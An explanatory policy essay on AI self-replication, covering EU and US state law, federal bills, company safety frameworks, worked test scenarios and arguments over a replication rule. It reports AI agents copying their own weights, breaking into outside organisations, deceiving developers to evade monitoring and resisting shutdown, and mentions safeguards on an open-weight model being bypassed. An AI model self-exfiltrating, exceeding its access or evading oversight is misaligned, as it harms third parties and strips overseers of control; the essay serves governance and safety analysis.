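Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws instead, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable. His concern about speed is reasonable, since there has been no progress on the Seoul thresholds in more than two years. But prosecuting a developer does not remove copies from machines in other countries, and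 governments need one another's help to do that.

They also need people who can do the work. According to figures Gill cited before Bridgetown, high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six. Copies of a self-propagating AI would probably last longest where nobody was available to find them. Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI skills and capacity in poorer countries, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors. Spending some of that money on incident response would help countries worried about access as well as those worried about losing control.

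## What laws and company policies require

No law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois forbids companies from building a model that can copy itself. The EU's rules come closest to addressing self-replication directly, by requiring developers of the most advanced models to consider it before release. The state laws mostly require companies to publish safety policies and report serious accidents, and let them choose which dangerous abilities to test for. Companies' own policies therefore matter a good deal, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all given self-replication less weight in theirs since 2024.

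### The European Union

The *EU AI Act* (2024) regulates AI according to risk. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models trained with fewer operations if it judges them equally capable.

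Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists risks that international bodies have identified, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" or training other models. The wording closely follows the G7's code of conduct. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not impose duties. The Act's articles require developers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they do not mention self-replication.

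The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names self-replication as one possible source. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must therefore assess it even if they think it is unlikely.

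For loss of control, a signatory has to:

1. define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached
2. test the model with up-to-date methods, including open-ended tests that might turn up unexpected behaviour
3. estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be
4. decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail

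If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it. This is nearly a red line, but the company decides where to draw it. It could set a level for self-replication specifically or for something broader, such as the ability to evade oversight.

By the time the company releases a model, it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, so officials can see what the model did. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

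The Code also counts "model self-exfiltration", in which a model takes its own weights out of secure storage, as an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. However, a company need not protect a model's weights if a more capable open-weight model is already available, and the security duties end once the company publishes the weights. These exceptions make sense for theft, since nobody needs to steal a public file, but they leave copies that spread after publication unaddressed, so the important decision about an open-weight model is the one made before release.

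The AI Office has supervised these rules since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of any of the three American states, but the AI Office may not have enough people to use them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

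### Three American states

California passed the first of the state laws, *California SB 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

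All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws also share their main definitions, almost word for word.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition does not list self-replication, but it would easily cover a worm that spread on its own and did as much damage as NotPetya.

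None of the three laws defines loss of control, although all three use the phrase in their lists of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report. The list has four items:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
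- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The first three items require harm to have happened already. If a model copied its weights to a server in another country and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the deception item applied. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it in California, because that would depend on whether the agents had deceived the company to defeat its controls and whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

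| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Over 10²⁵ (presumption) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Definitions mention self-replication | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
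| Takes effect | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety policies and audits from 2028 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state laws are more useful before anything goes wrong. A large developer must publish a safety policy, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, and manages the risk that a model used internally might get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. These reports could help catch a problem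 well before release. The agents at OpenAI were being used internally when they attacked Hugging Face.

But the company chooses the thresholds, and these laws do not require its framework to cover self-replication. A company that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The California law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, which may prove more useful than this protection. It could in principle ask companies for their replication test results without waiting for the legislature.

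From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether they have followed the law's rules on frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this the first such audit requirement for frontier models in any state. The auditor must have relevant expertise and can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but if that framework doesn't mention replication, the auditor may have nothing to report on the subject.

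### Congress and the White House

No US federal statute sets comparable rules. The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder measures.

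Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A small model that can copy itself between badly protected servers would meet neither definition.

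The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary does not list these traits, so they may or may not include self-replication. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. How the final text treats self-replication would matter a lot, because models that can copy themselves are already public. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, objects to the precursor provisions as a whole on similar grounds, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

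A more modest House bill, Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, does name self-replication. It would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, into ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication, self-preservation and goals of their own, and to prevent them. The bill would not impose limits on developers.

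The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president, who wants the government to use that term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines cover how companies organise and check their safety work and do not restrict what any model may do. A company that missed one would be embarrassed and might anger the White House, but it would not be fined under the Accord.

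### How companies moved their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote self-replication into their first safety policies. All three policies worked roughly the same way. The company named a dangerous capability, tested for it, and promised stronger safeguards if a model reached it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 required the company to apply its next level of safeguards if a model showed early signs of autonomous replication, measured as passing half of a set of related tasks. These safeguards included tighter security around the model's weights and stricter conditions on release. If the company couldn't put them in place in time, it promised to pause.

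In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with what it called a checkpoint, which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this ability as a step towards both automated AI research and autonomous replication. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require them.

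Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, has no threshold for replication. It focuses on chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and models that are trusted and capable enough to carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It said that thresholds had proved harder to judge than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest safety standards alone. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

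These are reasons for rewriting the whole policy, and they don't show that replication is harmless. Anthropic was still thinking about replication eight months later, when its researchers warned about household devices. But it has dropped the rule that a particular test result leads to a particular safeguard.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, had a category for model autonomy. A model would reach the highest level, "Critical", if it could survive and replicate profitably in the outside world with minimal human instruction, or get its own weights past the company's security. OpenAI said it would not develop such a model further until safeguards had reduced the risk.

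In April 2025 OpenAI divided dangerous capabilities into two groups. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards when they reach set thresholds. It placed autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) among its research categories, which it studies without setting such thresholds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be sudden or irreversible. The company judged that ARA did not yet meet all of these criteria, but promised to work on threat models and tests and left open the possibility of tracking ARA later.

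OpenAI also defined the research category narrowly, as severe harm that a replicating model could do without the capabilities OpenAI tracks in other categories. A model that spreads by breaking into computers should therefore come under cybersecurity. This is a reasonable way to avoid double counting, and it covers the worms in the 2026 experiments fairly well. It works less well for a system that pays for rented servers through fraud, because such a system might not need exceptional hacking skill.

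Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed a similar course. The first version (May 2024) had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to keep additional copies of itself running on rented hardware. The second (February 2025) dropped this threshold and added others for models that can reason well enough to secretly undermine human control. The third (September 2025) gave more attention to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down, which is close to the EU Code's definition of loss of control. It has no separate threshold for self-replication, though a replicating model could fall under that heading.

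Evidence against removing the thresholds has grown while companies have been removing them. One of OpenAI's criteria was whether a risk could be measured, and the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication abilities, in the same month as OpenAI's new framework. METR considered rogue replication a more severe risk than OpenAI did. The timing of Anthropic's change looks particularly awkward because Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month, had the highest success rate in the Palisade copying tests.

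Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft of Anthropic's new policy, approved of its emphasis on openness but worried about the loss of fixed thresholds. He told *Time* that danger might now build gradually, without any single moment that causes alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risks were not keeping pace with the models.

This objection is strong for replication, where models have gone from never succeeding to succeeding in most attempts within a few generations. A fixed threshold forces someone to make a decision as the success rate rises. The companies can fairly reply that the old thresholds were crude and that copying between machines in a laboratory is a poor measure of danger. But that is an argument for a better threshold, and none of the three has yet published one for replication.

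The state laws require companies to comply with their frameworks, but a company can keep its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a document specifically for the California law and described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not automatically break the law.

### One test result under each set of rules

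Suppose a large American company has trained a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations and is about to release it in Europe and the United States. Researchers tell the model to copy itself inside a sealed test network. Nothing leaves the network, but in six of ten runs the model installs its own weights and a working harness on a second machine.

If the company has signed the EU Code, it must consider this result when it assesses loss of control. With only ten runs, the true success rate could be from about 26% to 88%. If the company had set its limit at 50%, it would therefore have good reason, given the required safety margin, to treat the limit as crossed even if the model had succeeded only four times. It would then have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going on. If it had set no limit for replication, it could conclude that the risk was acceptable because the weights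 were well protected, and explain this to the AI Office. Officials could challenge that explanation or order changes.

In California, the company would not have to report the test as an incident. It would have to apply its own framework, including any provisions on replication. When it released the model, it would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and it could not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. If it considered the result relevant to its internal use of the model, the result would belong in its next confidential summary to the state. New York will require much the same from January. Illinois will too, except that its framework rules start in 2028. The White House Accord would add an outside auditor but no duty related to this result.

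Not all of the companies' earlier policies would have covered a model that copied itself to a machine researchers provided. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards if the model had done equally well on the policy's list of tasks. A model reached OpenAI's "Critical" level only if it could survive in the outside world, and Google DeepMind's threshold only if it could find and rent its own hardware, so this result would have met neither. Today, it would lead to further study at OpenAI and feed into broader assessments of sabotage or loss of control at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under all these policies, the company could still release the model if it judged the risk acceptable and followed the required procedures.

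Suppose that the model copies its weights to a rented server outside the company, without being told to, and nobody is hurt. Under the EU Code, the company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that. In the three states, whether the company had to report would depend on the deception item in the list of critical incidents. Copying its weights secretly might well qualify, but the company would be the first to judge whether the copying had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

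If it did qualify, the copies could multiply before the company had to report it. A population that doubled every 71 hours, as in the earlier example with television boxes, would double in the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, roughly triple in the EU's five days, and grow about 34-fold in California's 15. The company would presumably start looking for the copies at once, but other people couldn't help until they knew about the incident.

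The rules have least to say about a small open-weight model that a criminal sets loose. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that spread through four countries in the Palisade demonstration, probably falls below all the thresholds. A common rule of thumb for the operations used in training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the Qwen3 models of 2025, then training took about

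6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 58% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the American one. The criminal would be breaking ordinary laws against hacking, but someone would have to find them to enforce those laws. The Commission could still decide that the model posed a systemic risk, but the resulting duties would fall on Alibaba, which cannot switch off the copies.

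## Arguments for and against a rule on self-replication

The simplest rule on self-replication would forbid letting an AI system set up copies of itself without human approval. Supporters see this as a minimum standard of responsible development. A stricter rule, like the one scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, would forbid building systems that can copy themselves without human help. A rule could also be conditional. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), a statement on AI and nuclear weapons, says that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". The same condition would suit self-replication well, because the main worry is that nobody could halt the copies.

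### Acting before the first outbreak

Governments often regulate a technology after accidents have shown what can go wrong. That works when people can repair the damage and learn from it, but much less well if the first serious failure leaves copies of an AI that nobody can fully remove. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, told The Guardian that soon nobody would be able to stop a rogue AI, as Futurism reported. If he is right, governments would need to adopt a rule before the first outbreak for it to work.

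Sceptics answer that this is speculation. O'Reilly, the security expert who commented on Palisade's experiments, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less frightening with even a medium level of monitoring. Many technologies could in theory do lasting harm, and a government that restricted all of them in advance would give up a great deal for nothing. Early rules can also address the wrong risk. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold was about a model that could keep copies running on rented hardware, whereas the agents in the main 2026 experiments broke into machines.

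The more burdensome a rule is, the more evidence it needs. Requiring approval for new copies would mean some extra bookkeeping for most companies, so it could be worth having even if a permanent outbreak is unlikely. A ban on every model able to replicate would be far more burdensome, because the ability seems to come with being good at programming. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a good argument for requiring approval, but it justifies a ban only for someone who thinks the danger is much greater.

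### When one developer's failure falls on others

The incidents of 2026 showed that people outside an AI company can suffer from its mistakes. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Meta acknowledged one of its models had hacked another company after an error in a test gave it internet access. American state lawmakers called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They argued that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep their models from going rogue.

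A developer has too little reason to prevent harm when other people bear most of the losses. Suppose better safeguards would cost it $20 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a $10 billion outbreak by one percentage point. They would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year, so they would benefit society overall. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the safeguards would save it $10 million a year, so it would lose money by adopting them. Liability law could close this gap, but only if victims can prove whose model attacked them and the developer can afford to pay.

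But a rule for developers doesn't bind criminals, who can use open-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the problem extends beyond one Chinese model. Canal, whose company EquiStamp studied the question with the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

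Supporters can reply that limits on release at least give defenders time. Anthropic first offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say this gave them a head start before attackers had anything comparable. The head start lasted about five months, which is useful but short for organisations that take months to install a patch. One developer that publishes a capable model can also undo the restraint of all the others. Such a rule would probably do more to prevent accidents at careful companies than to stop deliberate attacks.

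### Routine copying and human approval

Few legitimate projects need an AI system to make copies of itself that nobody has approved. A company that expects a busy morning can authorise extra copies the night before, and researchers who study AI worms can approve an experiment before it starts. So the rule would seem to restrict very little legitimate work.

However, computers copy software all the time, and companies increasingly let agents manage servers. If a person had to approve every copy, the work would slow down or the approval would become meaningless. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each copy would approve 960 in an eight-hour day and understand hardly any of them. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) discuss a red line that depends on meaningful human approval, but acknowledge that the criteria for such approval "remain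 unclear".

The best solution is probably to approve limits instead of individual copies. A person would specify which machines an agent may use, how many copies it may run and when they must stop, and would keep a way of stopping them sooner. Copies within the limits would need no further permission, and any copy outside them would break the rule, even if the agent had an ordinary reason for making it. This would also settle some awkward cases, such as the Shanghai load test, in which nobody told the agents how many copies they could make. An operator who set no limit on copies in a real system would be at fault before the agent did anything.

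Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source harness that sends requests to a language model. An agent like this can spread by copying the text files, without moving any weights. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, this isn't self-replication if the copies all depend on the same model elsewhere. But according to the essay, such agents could do harm much as computer viruses do and be similarly hard to shut down, although they are unlikely to be an existential threat.

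A rule that covered only complete copies would not apply to text-file agents, or to a model that installs a smaller model on other devices, as GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's test. Extending the rule to every agent that starts another agent would bring in a lot of ordinary software, because agents routinely start helpers to do part of a job. Approved limits would make the broader rule easier to comply with, since most helpers would stay within them, but small companies would still have more paperwork. Lawmakers might reasonably start with copies that have their own weights, because a developer can at least cut off text-file agents that rely on its closed model.

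### Banning the ability or the act

A clear line may be easier to agree on than a general standard of safety. Whether a model is safe depends on which harms people care about and how much risk they accept, whereas whether a copy is running on an unapproved machine is a question of fact. Governments that disagree about censorship or military AI could still agree on the answer. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) took a similar approach, asking for "do-not-cross" limits. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted an "uphill battle" to turn the call into action, and so far it has been right.

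The line is less clear when policymakers must decide whether the rule forbids the ability to replicate or the act. The Sanders–Casar bill targets abilities. According to MeriTalk, it would prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and a new federal agency would supervise the removal of those capabilities. Del Schlangen objects in Reason that such a ban would catch AI already in use. This objection is especially strong for replication, because small models that can copy themselves are already public. A ban on the ability would also need to set a minimum success rate, because it is unclear whether a model that succeeds once in ten attempts counts as able to replicate.

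A ban on the act avoids these problems but may apply too late. Laws against burglary work tolerably well after the event because a burglar in prison can't keep burgling houses, but copies of an AI system could keep spreading after a court had convicted the person who released them.

A law could combine the two approaches by forbidding unapproved replication and treating the ability to replicate as a reason for precautions. A company whose model could replicate itself in tests could still sell it, but would first have to protect the weights, limit which machines its agents can reach and show that it could find and stop unapproved copies. Early company policies worked roughly like this. This rule would be less clear-cut than a red line, and people would argue about the test, but it would be much more specific than an instruction to be safe.

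### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues propose a list of specific precautions, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. The 13 authors include researchers from American and Chinese institutions, among them Xudong Pan and Min Yang, who also worked on the Fudan copying experiments. The proposal mainly addresses AI systems that automate AI research, but part of it would also help against self-replication.

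| What developers should do | By when | How it bears on replication |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe | Before agents automate most internal research and engineering | Indirectly, by making sabotage harder to hide |
| Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Before agents automate most internal research and engineering | Directly, by exposing unapproved copies on company machines |
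| Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research | Before agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Indirectly, by giving others time to prepare |
| Stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software, including weights | Before agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Directly, by keeping a closed model from copying itself elsewhere |

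The safeguard on computing power targets agents that use a company's machines for their own purposes. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes processors meant for experiments and uses them to work on copying itself to new machines. They recommend monitoring, limits on how much computing power an experiment can use, and a plan for restricting suspicious agents and shutting them down if necessary. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices, found that few leading AI companies had published such a plan for a model that resists control, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*.

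Protecting the weights is harder. The security would have to withstand AI systems, disloyal employees and very well-funded attackers, and Clymer and colleagues expect building it to take years. It would also have to withstand the AI agents that help run it, unless there is strong evidence that those agents are trustworthy.

The deadline for this safeguard seems too late for a rule on replication. It falls when agents could quickly, for example within a year, become capable of disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people, using relatively little computing power and only a handful of human helpers. A model can copy itself long before that. In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed another model in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. A replication rule could use the same safeguard but tie the deadline to the results of copying tests.

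Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and their proposal is not binding. They also warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began that month would not expect to finish before the spring of 2027. The last safeguard does not help with an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

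### Checking on rivals

A company or country may refuse limits if it can't tell whether its rivals are following them. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* calls Anthropic's idea of an option to pause AI development "untenable", partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek could easily ignore a plea from the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* takes the risk more seriously but argues that Anthropic has understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling self-improving AI. Some supporters of a slowdown concede much of this. In a July 2026 letter, employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, according to Fortune (2026).

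These are objections to slowing AI development, and they apply only partly to replication. Unapproved copying is in some ways harder to detect than unapproved training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wants a law requiring all AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database, where outsiders could watch for anything alarming, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. This might expose a secret attempt to train a more powerful model, but a finished model can copy itself without any training run.

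On the other hand, rivals have less reason to cheat. A company that secretly trains a better model gets ahead of its competitors, but one whose model spreads out of control would face lawsuits and angry governments. The main exception is a government that wants to use an AI worm as a weapon, and a promise between companies would not restrain it. Even companies that don't want an outbreak would save money by skimping on precautions.

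Inspectors should therefore concentrate on companies' precautions. They could check whether a company tests its models for replication, protects the weights and can account for every copy on its own machines. AI Safety Connect's September statement calls for similar outside checks on self-improvement. Inspectors could not prove that no hidden copy exists, but they could catch a company that had no means of finding one. Such inspections would work between the United States and China only if both let in inspectors they trust, which neither has agreed to do.

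### Warnings from companies that sell AI

Some of the most prominent warnings about self-replication come from Anthropic, which has a lot to gain if people believe them. Engadget noted that the company published its research on household devices shortly before it filed to sell shares to the public. A month earlier, according to Geo News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI could hijack "the entire internet" within a year or sooner. Warnings that AI is dangerous can also promote it, because they imply that it is powerful. In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, Jones (2025) observes that with AI marketing, "the more apocalyptic the better", and that alarming disclosures have strengthened Anthropic's reputation for openness.

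Some people also suspect that companies want rules that hurt their competitors. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a long-running argument that AI leaders play up fears of rogue AI to get regulation that suits them. A strict rule on open-weight models would suit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, because it would heavily burden Alibaba and Z.ai, whose free models compete with Anthropic's products.

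Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies fear one another's recklessness, because each knows that the others are under the same pressure to release models quickly. Jones also cites research suggesting that scandals usually damage a company's image, which would make frightening disclosures a risky way to advertise. Commercial motives can lead companies to reassure the public as easily as to alarm it. Axios reports that Amodei himself has said AI companies have little incentive to be honest about the risks. Nvidia and Meta also have products to sell, and their heads want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown.

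The case for a rule does not depend on trusting Anthropic. Academics in Shanghai and Toronto did some of the most important experiments, and the Beijing scientists proposed their red line more than two years before Anthropic's post. Some of the campaigners who warn about losing control of AI are also among the company's fiercest critics. The Future of Life Institute, for example, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), so it is unlikely to be doing Anthropic's marketing.

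Motive matters when a company proposes the wording of a law. If a seller of closed models asks only for limits on open weights, lawmakers should want strong independent evidence. They can take the company more seriously if it also accepts outside inspections of the agents it uses internally, since those would burden the company itself.

### Network defences

Some security experts would rather protect computers than restrict models. Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor, thinks the right response to AI worms is mostly what the field has recommended for years: install patches, isolate devices from one another and use good passwords. These measures have advantages over a rule for developers. They help a server resist a worm whether it came from a criminal, a hostile government or an accident at an AI company. They also keep out ordinary malware and don't require a treaty.

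Its weakness is that people have known about these measures for decades and still often neglect them. The Claude models that broke into three organisations used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Better passwords also do little against an AI system that pays for its servers with stolen money, because the cloud provider accepts it as a customer. Cloud providers would need different defences, such as better checks on who is renting their servers.

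Limits on developers and stronger defences can achieve more together than either does alone. Suppose four AI systems start spreading separately, each from a single copy, and each line has a 45% chance of dying out early, as in the earlier example. The chance that all four die out is about 4%. If a rule halved the number of outbreaks to two, the chance that all of them die out would rise to 20%. If better defences instead raised each line's chance of dying out to 70%, it would rise to 24%. With both measures, it would rise to 49%. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers recommend making systems harder to infect while preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

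The two approaches do conflict over open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems as well as attackers break in. Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and a small hospital or a security team in a poor country may never be given that kind of access, but either could download an open model without asking anyone. Clymer and colleagues add that the spread of AI could strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, although they favour caution once models can rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes.

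A ban on the ability to replicate could also stop research that defenders need. The Toronto and Palisade teams built systems that spread from machine to machine, and defenders can learn from the results what to prepare for. A rule requiring approval would allow such experiments, because people authorised them and kept them on machines set aside for the purpose.
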